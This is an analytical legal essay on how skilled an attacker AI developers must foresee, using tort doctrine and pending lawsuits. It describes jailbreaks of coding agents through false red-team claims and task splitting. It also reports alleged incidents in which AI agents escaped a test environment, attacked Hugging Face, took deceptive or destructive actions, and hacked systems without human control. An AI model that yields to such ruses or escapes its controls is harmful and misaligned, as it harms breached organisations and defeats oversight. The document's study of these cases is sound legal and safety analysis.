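# How skilled an attacker must AI developers foresee before releasing a model?

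## What is the question, and what kinds of attacker does it concern?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release general-purpose AI models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Criminals and governments can use the same abilities to do harm. Developers therefore add safeguards against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and banning accounts. No safeguard stops everyone, and the people who try to get past them range in skill from amateurs typing requests to intelligence services. The question is which of these attackers a developer must reasonably foresee, and test against, before releasing a model.

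The first kind of attacker is an amateur. In June 2026 security researchers at OALABS described one who had copied Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, onto someone else's server. The server's owner found the intrusion and gave the researchers the whole working directory, with more than 1,000 logged sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker typed vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. He usually got round the agent's reluctance by claiming to belong to an authorised red team, a group hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. When a request failed, he reworded it. Claude flagged nine policy violations across the sessions and Codex flagged one. He breached at least 14 companies.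 He also asked Claude to edit his resume, which had his full name on it. According to Kashif's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026), he used Claude Opus, which was not Anthropic's most capable model.

Now suppose a team of specialists wants to break into the same 14 companies with the same model, but the red-team story no longer works. The team studies the model for six months, spends heavily on automated attacks, and finds a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. This second case is invented, but Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows for techniques that take "months of specialist work" to obtain.

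Is the developer responsible in both cases? The 14 companies suffer the same harm in each, but I think most people would blame the developer in the first and hesitate in the second.

That reaction does not settle where the line falls between the two cases. It also assumes that the specialists keep their method secret, but a jailbreak that took six months to find may take a minute to copy once somebody publishes it.

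Real cases often fall between the extremes. The security company Gambit told Claims Journal that an unknown person used Claude against Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025 and took 150 gigabytes of data (*Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). Claude at first warned of malicious intent, and it flagged an instruction to delete logs as a sign that the work was illegitimate. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which worked. Gambit does not believe a foreign government was involved. The transcripts clearly show that the attacker was persistent, which takes only time, but nobody has established how skilled they were.

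### What a developer can do before release

A developer can begin by testing what the model makes possible and for whom. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. The difference, called uplift, is how much better someone does with the model than with the other tools available. An explanation of uranium enrichment may be all that a state with a nuclear programme lacks, but a novice who gets the same explanation from a model still has no centrifuges.

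The next safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. On a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch the exchange and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. As a result, the model turns down some routine debugging requests from ordinary programmers. The OALABS researchers thought broader refusals a poor remedy because thousands of honest security professionals describe their work exactly as the amateur described his, and because an attacker can switch to a less restrictive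 model.

Restricting access avoids some of this trade-off. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive work. But a company can restrict access only by what it knows about its users. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models that month, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone.

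Monitoring catches some misuse that refusals and classifiers miss, though often late. In the Mexican case, Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's findings, but the data had already been taken. A developer can also delay general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview limited to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, some weeks before the planned general release.

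Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, but developers can make models much harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. If the effort required can vary that much, it makes sense to ask how hard to jailbreak a developer should make a model.

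The answer depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Users reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts and fix a weakness the day after someone reports it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. The developer can still test such a model and train it to refuse harmful requests, but it cannot monitor private copies, recall them or force a fix on them. It must therefore rely almost entirely on the decisions it makes before release. Criminals know that private copies are not monitored. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found forum users advising one another to run open models themselves for this reason. They lose little capability by doing so. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed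 about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Two kinds of skill

An attacker needs some bypass skill, which is the ability to get past a model's safeguards, and some subject skill, which is ability in the harmful activity itself, such as hacking or biology. Someone can be strong in one and weak in the other. Anthropic's draft scale scores the two separately. One axis measures how far a jailbreak's output would take someone beyond existing tools, and whether it would help experts or only novices. Another measures how much expertise with language models an attacker needs to use the jailbreak.

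The amateur with the resume had little of either. His ruse was the obvious one, and Claude supplied the hacking.

A man whom Seoul police arrested in October 2026 knew far more about the subject. Police accuse him of leading a ring that broke into about 90 organisations over 13 months, 60 of them in 44 days after he started using an AI coding agent and an automated intrusion-testing system called Artex. 何's *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (2026) reports that he had studied art and sport, had no formal training in computing, and told investigators that he learned from YouTube and blogs. But he had also staged mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, and The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he learned to hack there. He is the best available example of high subject skill with low bypass skill, though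 何's report mentions no jailbreak and he may never have needed one.

An attacker can also have the reverse combination, high bypass skill and no subject skill. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the British institute's red team asked an AI system for a lethal recipe, was refused, and used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the system complied. Writing that algorithm takes considerable skill with language models but no experience of making weapons, so such an attacker could obtain the recipe, though they might not be able to follow it.

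The hypothetical team of specialists has both kinds of skill if its members know how to break into companies and how to break a model.

The word "sophisticated" blurs the difference between how skilled an attacker is and how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic used it to describe an espionage campaign that it detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code into attempting to infiltrate roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The espionage was sophisticated, but that does not show how hard it was to get Claude Code to take part, which matters more for judging the developer. If spies get past a safeguard with a story that any amateur could tell, the fact that they are spies does not excuse the safeguard's failure.

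### Four levels of attacker

Attackers also differ in money, time and staff. Four levels cover the range:

| Level | Training and resources | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | No special training; public tools and instructions | The attacker who breached 14 companies |
| Skilled criminal | Professional experience and modest money; works alone or in a small group | The alleged leader of the Seoul ring |
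| Expert team | Several specialists, months of time and a substantial budget, but no state behind them | The invented team above |
| State team | The staff, money and intelligence resources of a government | The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign |

The levels are a simplification, because one person can be at different levels for the two kinds of skill. The Seoul suspect was at the "skilled criminal" level in hacking but, as far as anyone has reported, an amateur at jailbreaking. A model's threshold is the highest level of skill and effort that its safeguards must withstand. A threshold of "skilled criminal" means little unless we know whether the skill is in jailbreaking, the crime, or both.

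### What the law already requires

In the United States and other common-law countries, such as Britain and Canada, the starting point is negligence. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that negligence law already covers AI developers, because a company owes the general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

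If one of the 14 companies sued, the easiest point to argue would probably be that someone in its position was foreseeably at risk. Breach would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The attacker's bypass skill matters most here, because a developer that fails to stop a six-month expert effort may still have taken all reasonable care. Subject skill matters more to causation, because an accomplished hacker might have broken in without the model, while the man who typed "recon this" very likely could not have. Causation also raises the question of whether a criminal's own choice relieves the developer of liability. Damage is not straightforward, because the general duty protects people's bodies and property, with more limited duties for other kinds of injury, and stolen data does not fit neatly under property. The logs also did not confirm that the attacker made any money from what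 he took.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so strong safeguards would not by themselves defeat a claim. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that releasing the most capable models could conceivably qualify, but they noted that courts rarely recognise new activities as abnormally dangerous and usually decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. That last limit might, oddly, favour a developer that releases its model's weights, and so gives up control of the model, over one that keeps the model on its own servers.

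Product liability is a separate body of law that makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. It mixes strict rules with others close to negligence, though people often call it strict, and the mixture varies by state. It may not apply to AI models at all. As of 2024, few courts had considered whether software is a product, and most of those seemed to hold that it is not unless it comes inside a physical product. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought there was a real possibility that some states would decide otherwise for AI.

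Each of these claims for damages needs a victim, and a court decides after the harm whether the developer took enough care against that particular attacker. A regulator can instead set a requirement in advance and punish a company for missing it even if nobody has been hurt. Courts treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but they do not normally treat compliance as a complete defence.

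Governments can also step in without a settled rule. The US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic mentions no victim in its account. It found in its own tests that several less capable models could do the same, and it complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

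Tort law's general rules refer to reasonable care and foreseeable harm, but they don't specify how skilled an attacker developers must foresee. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. They expected states to disagree about liability for misuse by third parties, much as states already do in the case of gun manufacturers.

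## When is a company liable for a criminal's misuse of what it sells?

American courts sometimes make a company pay for a crime that somebody else chose to commit. A landlord who leaves the front door lock broken may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks, but the shop that sold the intruder his crowbar almost certainly won't. An AI developer resembles the shop because its product has many honest uses. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer also resembles the landlord because it controls access.

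Suppose one of the 14 companies in the OALABS logs had been a hospital, and a patient had died because the break-in shut down its computers. Nobody has reported such a case, but the example involves a death because suing over stolen data is difficult. The patient's family sues the developer of the agent that the attacker used, and the developer replies that the attacker is to blame.

The usual American rules for such a case are in the Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often adopt these rules but don't have to. Under the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Leaving a door unlocked, for example,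 can be careless because an intruder might come in. So the developer cannot defeat the family's claim just by pointing out that the attacker was a criminal.

The drafters of section 19 did not want this principle to make businesses liable for ordinary commerce. In comment h, which Ramakrishnan quotes at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they observed that a good roadside display may distract drivers, that some people who buy cars will drive them irresponsibly, and that some adults who buy guns will use them for improper purposes. They thought it would be troublesome to start sending claims against these businesses to juries. A judge should first decide whether public policy allows that category of claim. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licences.

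In an American negligence case, the judge rules on duty and the jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless. If the judge finds no duty, the family's case ends before a jury hears how easily the red-team story worked, and it makes no difference whether the attacker was an amateur or a state.

### Why gun makers usually win

The best-known ruling of this kind is *Hamilton v. Beretta*. In 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in Brooklyn. They argued that the companies had marketed and distributed guns so carelessly that a steady supply reached criminals and minors in New York. Four years later, a jury found that 15 of the 25 manufacturers still in the case had been careless. It awarded a young shooting survivor and his mother about $4 million from three of them.

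The federal appeals court was unsure whether New York law recognised such a duty, so it asked New York's highest court, which answered no in 2001. The judges did not doubt that criminals would foreseeably use some of the guns, but they held that foreseeability does not create a duty by itself and only helps to define how far an existing duty extends. A company ordinarily has no duty to control strangers unless its relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. In this case, a gun passed from the manufacturer to a licensed distributor, then to a dealer, a buyer and perhaps a thief before anyone fired it. The number of possible plaintiffs was enormous. The plaintiffs also had no evidence of how much careless marketing had added to the danger they already faced from other guns in circulation. That added danger is close to what AI researchers now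 call uplift.

The court left open the possibility that a manufacturer could be liable if, for example, it knew that particular dealers were supplying the illegal market. Courts in other states were more willing to let such claims proceed. In 2002, Ohio's supreme court allowed Cincinnati to pursue its suit against gun makers.

Congress then settled most of the disagreement with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most suits against makers and sellers of firearms for harm resulting from a third party's criminal misuse. The Act still allows some suits, such as those against a seller who hands a gun to someone it should know is dangerous, or who knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Someone shot by a criminal can rarely use the exception for defective guns, because the Act treats a deliberate criminal shot as the sole legal cause of the injury.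 In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously applied the Act to reject a suit by Mexico over guns that reached its drug cartels. The Act does not cover software companies, so an AI developer would have to persuade a court to reach a similar result without it.

A court would have trouble applying all of *Hamilton* to a hosted model. A gun maker never deals with the person who fires the gun and cannot disable the gun after selling it. Anthropic's servers received the amateur's orders, Claude flagged some of them as violations, and Anthropic can close an account. The New York court's concern about remoteness therefore has little force here. Its concern about the number of plaintiffs has more, since almost anyone who relies on a computer could be a victim. The analogy is much stronger for developers of open-weight models, who give up control of their product as completely as a gun maker does.

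### When the criminal's choice ends the developer's liability

Even if the judge finds a duty and the jury finds the developer careless, the developer can argue that the attacker's decision was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability.

Section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If the attacker had run over a pedestrian while dictating orders to his AI agent, the developer would not be liable, even if the attacker would have stayed at home without the agent. Safeguards against hacking are not meant to prevent traffic accidents. Section 34 applies the same test when another person's independent act, or a force of nature, also contributes to the harm.

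The older Second Restatement dealt with crime more directly. Under section 449, if a defendant was careless at least partly because a third person was likely to act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. Otherwise the duty to guard against the act would be worthless. For example, a landlord who fails to mend a lock needed to keep intruders out can't escape liability because the harm was done by an intruder.

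The hospital case seems to fit this rule well. The reason to train an agent to refuse hacking requests, and to monitor what it does, is that some users will try to hack with it. If the developer took these precautions carelessly, the attacker's crime is the hazard they were meant to guard against. The rule may also matter to the family because the attacker, who is apparently looking for work, is unlikely to have the money to pay a judgment. Under the Restatement, a defendant that failed to guard against a specific risk of deliberate harm may have to pay the criminal's share as well as its own, though states differ on this.

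English law starts from a position less generous to victims. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, left an island camp at night while their supervisors were in bed and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty, largely because its officers had control of the boys. Lord Reid added that a person's intervening act normally breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely to happen", not merely foreseeable.

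The same court was less willing to impose liability in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow. A retailer had bought a disused cinema and left it empty. Vandals broke in and started a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. The retailer did not know that anyone had been lighting fires there, and the court held it not liable. Lord Goff reasoned that people have no general duty to stop others from deliberately causing damage. He allowed exceptions where the defendant has a special relationship with one of the parties, has control over the wrongdoer, or has created a source of danger that others will foreseeably set off. A claimant against an AI company would probably rely on the last exception, and would have to explain why a model that writes attack code is more like a store of fireworks than an empty cinema.

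### Should only a sophisticated jailbreak excuse the developer?

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses this defence for AI, mostly under UK law. A developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks its model breaks the chain of causation. Krook would require the developer to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the developer had sufficient safeguards against jailbreaking. Krook would also limit the defence to "sophisticated jailbreaking attempts", arguing that it would be unconscionable for a company to keep weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them.

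The idea behind this rule is sound, but Krook gives no test for sophistication. In the same article, he calls the espionage campaign of September 2025 a "sophisticated attack" because it would otherwise have needed a whole team of hackers. That is a reason to call the hacking sophisticated, but not the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the spies got Claude to take part by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. The amateur in the OALABS logs told much the same story, and a developer should not get the defence when a jailbreak relies on such a story.

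A rule that looked only at bypass skill would give the right answer in the easy cases, but often for the wrong reason. A claim over the specialists' six-month jailbreak would probably fail for lack of breach, before a court considered superseding cause. When the safeguards are weak and the attacker uses an elaborate jailbreak anyway, the better question is whether reasonable safeguards would have stopped him. If they would not have, the developer's carelessness made no difference and the claim fails on ordinary causation. If they would have, it is hard to see why the developer should benefit from the attacker's unnecessary effort.

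Krook's rule is even harder to apply to shared methods, because an amateur who copies an expert's published jailbreak is making an unsophisticated attempt with a sophisticated method. Under section 449, a court could instead ask whether the prospect of such copying was one of the reasons the developer needed to take care. It very likely was for a hosted model, because the developer can fix the model after a jailbreak is published.

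Requiring the developer to identify the user is also odd. Nobody has named the person who used Claude against Mexican government agencies. That may reflect badly on Anthropic's identity checks, but it isn't evidence of how well the model resisted jailbreaks. So a jailbreak's sophistication is useful evidence of whether the safeguards were reasonable and whether better ones would have helped, but it does not work well as a separate excuse.

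### How specific must the foresight be?

Everything so far depends on what the developer should have foreseen, and lawyers can accurately describe the same event in ways that make the harm look nearly certain or like a freak accident. The family would argue that the developer should have foreseen that a user would hack somebody with its agent. The developer would argue that it could not have foreseen that this user, with this wording, would get the agent to exploit this server, and that a hospital's systems would then fail in a way that killed a patient.

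*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) shows that American courts have no single answer, partly because they consider foreseeability at three stages. Courts in a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, reasoning that it depends on facts and so is for the jury to decide. Courts in most states still treat it as part of duty, and most of those look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm.

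Courts require less specific foresight when they decide whether the defendant was careless. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The jury need not find that either driver could have predicted the particular crash.

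At the last stage, proximate cause, the court decides whether the harm is connected closely enough to the carelessness. In one Connecticut case, the court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". But most courts also look closely at what happened to the particular plaintiff, and a claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected.

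Abungu wants judges to take the general view at the duty stage. They would accept that autonomous AI agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave the details of the case to the jury. The proposal covers physical and mental injury but not purely financial loss, and it applies to agents that work with little or no human supervision.

Several scholars have suggested that if developers can't predict what their model will do, a court can hardly blame them for failing to foresee the result. Abungu answers that developers chose to build unpredictable systems for the sake of performance, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence. They could have used simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but they preferred large neural networks because these perform better. They also chose to give their agents independence.

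Developers could object that no one knows how to build a useful general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so they had to choose between an unpredictable agent and none. They could also point to the money they spend on understanding their models. Abungu replies that this research mostly tries to repair a problem that the companies' own priorities created. That seems a little harsh, but the argument requires no bad motive, only that the developer knew when it released the agent that some of the agent's behaviour would surprise it.

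The argument was made for agents that go wrong by themselves, and it applies less well to misuse. The amateur's trick was easy to understand. He lied about being authorised, and an agent with the same information as a human assistant might reasonably have been suspicious. But because of the same design choices, a developer cannot list every wording that will defeat a model's training. If a strange string of characters makes a model drop its refusals, for example, a defendant would call that unforeseeable.

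Gabriel Weil, a law professor, takes a similar view of proximate cause. As Abungu reports, Weil would have judges find proximate cause if the developer should have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. This matters because a broad duty does little to help the family if the jury can still reject the claim because the chain of events was unpredictable. Abungu would keep the closer, more factual inquiry at the proximate cause stage to prevent liability from extending too far.

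Defendants have a serious case for the narrow view. A company can take precautions only against a danger that it knows about or should know about, and an engineer who knows only that "someone may misuse this" has little basis for choosing precautions. After an attack, the attacker's route looks obvious to everyone, including jurors, and courts try to guard against that hindsight. If "a user will commit a crime with the model" is also specific enough, every crime is foreseeable and foreseeability no longer limits liability. Defendants can also cite Ramakrishnan's point that a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that its developer finds misuse much harder to anticipate, and to insure against, than the maker of a model that only reads X-rays does.

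Developers can still take useful precautions without predicting an attacker's exact words. Monitoring an agent for signs that it is breaking into computers can work whether the attacker claims to be red-teaming, translates the request or uses a trick nobody has thought of yet. The narrow view is most persuasive when the only possible precaution requires knowing the trick in advance.

Neither view separates attackers by skill. On the general view, even the hypothetical specialists whose jailbreak took six months are foreseeable, because Anthropic has written that no model is likely to be fully jailbreak-proof. Even the amateur is unforeseeable if the view is narrow enough, because nobody predicted his exact sequence of prompts. A court that wants to hold the developer responsible for the amateur's attack but not the specialists' will need another basis for the distinction, most naturally what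 reasonable care required.

### A model that teaches a novice to hack

To test how far liability for misuse should go, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming extraordinarily well. A novice asks it the right questions, learns enough to break into databases, and then breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet and steals its contents. In another example, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more computers.

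Under a general rule of strict liability, both developers would have to pay simply because they released a model that made the crime possible. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject that result, and gives a general reason. A developer captures only part of the value of a model that teaches programming well. Most of it goes to the students, their employers and everyone who uses their software. A developer that had to bear all of the costs but received only some of the benefits might withhold a model that does much more good than harm.

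Strict liability could also make released models less useful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence law, the developer would pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified.

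An English judge gave one reply to this in 1880, in a case about a dangerous machine. If the profits from using a machine cannot cover the damage it does, the judge reasoned, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan answers that real markets do not work so neatly. Liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market. Another possible reply is that the government could impose strict liability and subsidize developers for the benefits they give everyone else, but it would have to work out the value of every use of a general-purpose model. These are good reasons to reject strict liability for ordinary teaching, but they are weaker for a capability with few honest uses, because the public loses much less from a refusal there.

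The example also differs from the OALABS case because the imaginary novice learned to hack and then did it himself, while Claude did much of the hacking for the real amateur. Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, the victim should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Read literally, that would cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers. A developer would answer that a model has not malfunctioned if someone deceived it. Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional injuries from such behaviour, which would help a company that lost data.

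But Ramakrishnan does not settle how far a developer should be liable in negligence when it foreseeably enables somebody else's crime. Courts may need to limit or tailor the duty in many contexts, for the same reasons that count against strict liability, and the article leaves the proper limits open. Developers would want to know those limits before releasing a model, but there is good reason not to set them yet. A rule that suits a programming tutor may not suit an agent that can attack a network by itself, and very few cases have tested either.

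Some people in the AI industry think developers should not be liable at all when others misuse their models. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 post by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who argued that liability should attach only to implementations that companies design for particular customers' needs, not to the underlying base models. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should face no liability for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

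Ng's position has some support in existing law. Courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component responsible when another company builds it into a dangerous product. If a hospital badly adapts a general model for diagnosis, most people would blame the hospital first. But the largest developers now also sell finished products. Anthropic and OpenAI designed Claude Code and Codex for programmers, and the amateur used them largely unmodified. Even on Ng's view, those companies would be responsible for them. The position would mainly protect a developer that publishes a model's weights for others to build on.

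### California's case against OpenAI

Courts have yet to apply most of these arguments to AI, but plaintiffs have started to make them. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's research environment, reached the public internet and attacked the site for about two and a half days. The agents were OpenAI's own, running on experimental models during tests, and no outside criminal had jailbroken them.

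The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," partly because of what OpenAI knew in general. The state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and knew that its models could find new vulnerabilities and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. The state says OpenAI nevertheless removed safeguards that its public models have and tested the experimental models in an environment with exploitable flaws.

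The other set concerns particular warnings. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's computing resources. The company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The total of more than 80 may include incidents after July, so it does not by itself show what OpenAI knew before the attack.

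If the state can prove the particular warnings, it will hardly need to argue about how specific foresight must be, because an earlier escape by similar agents from the same environment would satisfy nearly any version of the test. The general allegations are weaker on their own. Many companies have warned that AI could be used in cyberattacks, but a company cannot learn from such a warning which part of its testing environment will fail.

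OpenAI has acknowledged that models it was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. It says it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could weaken OpenAI's case on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major laboratory has identified.

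California is suing OpenAI under the state's public-nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the case will not produce a general ruling on negligence. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. No victim is claiming damages. Attorney General Rob Bonta explained the case in his newsletter a week after filing, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By late November, no ruling on any of the allegations had been reported.

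The reasoning about warnings could still apply to outside attackers. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that spies had deceived Claude with a story about defensive security testing. If the amateur's break-ins came after that, Anthropic could hardly claim to be surprised by his version of the story. The same goes for any jailbreak that somebody has published or reported to a developer. As Ramakrishnan also notices, a company may therefore prefer not to look for warnings that a plaintiff could later use against it.

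Four nonprofits have filed a related suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' agents, acting without human control, tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. This suit too concerns the companies' own agents, and the nonprofits seek an injunction rather than damages.

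### Suits over users' violence

The lawsuits closest to the hospital example come from a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed a federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. A widow has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. The plaintiffs were not OpenAI's customers. They say that a customer hurt them or their families with ChatGPT's help, so their suits directly raise the question of whether a company owes a duty to the victims of a third party's crime.

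OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. In one motion it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument relies on a narrow view of foreseeability. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that OpenAI did not need to know about this man, because it should have expected some users to plan violence. Three months before the shooting, the press had reported one such case, in which a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets and the speed of ammunition. Krook also recounts this case.

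In a later motion covering three of the suits, OpenAI argued instead that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about facts resembles comment h. Answering questions is ordinary and useful, like selling cars, and a court may not want juries to examine every answer that a criminal later finds helpful. The argument would be less convincing if the plaintiffs could show that ChatGPT encouraged the man, as one of them alleges, or that his messages made his purpose plain. The widow has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No rulings on these motions had been reported by the end of October 2026.

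OpenAI has described ChatGPT's answers as factual information, which suggests that if ChatGPT did help the gunman, he did not need a jailbreak. The courts may therefore decide whether a developer owes any duty to its users' victims without deciding how well its safeguards must resist someone who tries to defeat them. If they rule that OpenAI owed no duty, the strength of a developer's safeguards would be irrelevant in similar cases.

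Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, but many of their accusations echo claims that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida's negligence count could give a state court an early chance to say what care a developer owes the public, though the court might well decide the case on consumer-protection grounds and never reach the negligence claim.

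## How does an attacker's skill change what counts as reasonable care?

Once a judge rules that a developer owed a duty to the victims of its users' crimes, the jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. That usually means the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). Even a hobbyist is expected to know the techniques that any prudent AI modeller would know, but nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. A similar standard probably applies to knowledge of attacks. A developer ought to know that users pretend to belong to red teams, but it may not have to know a trick that would take specialists six months to find.

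To decide how much a developer should spend on stopping an attack it knows about, American lawyers often turn to a formula in Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the previous evening. While a tug was moving barges nearby, the *Anna C*'s mooring lines gave way, and it drifted against a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank.

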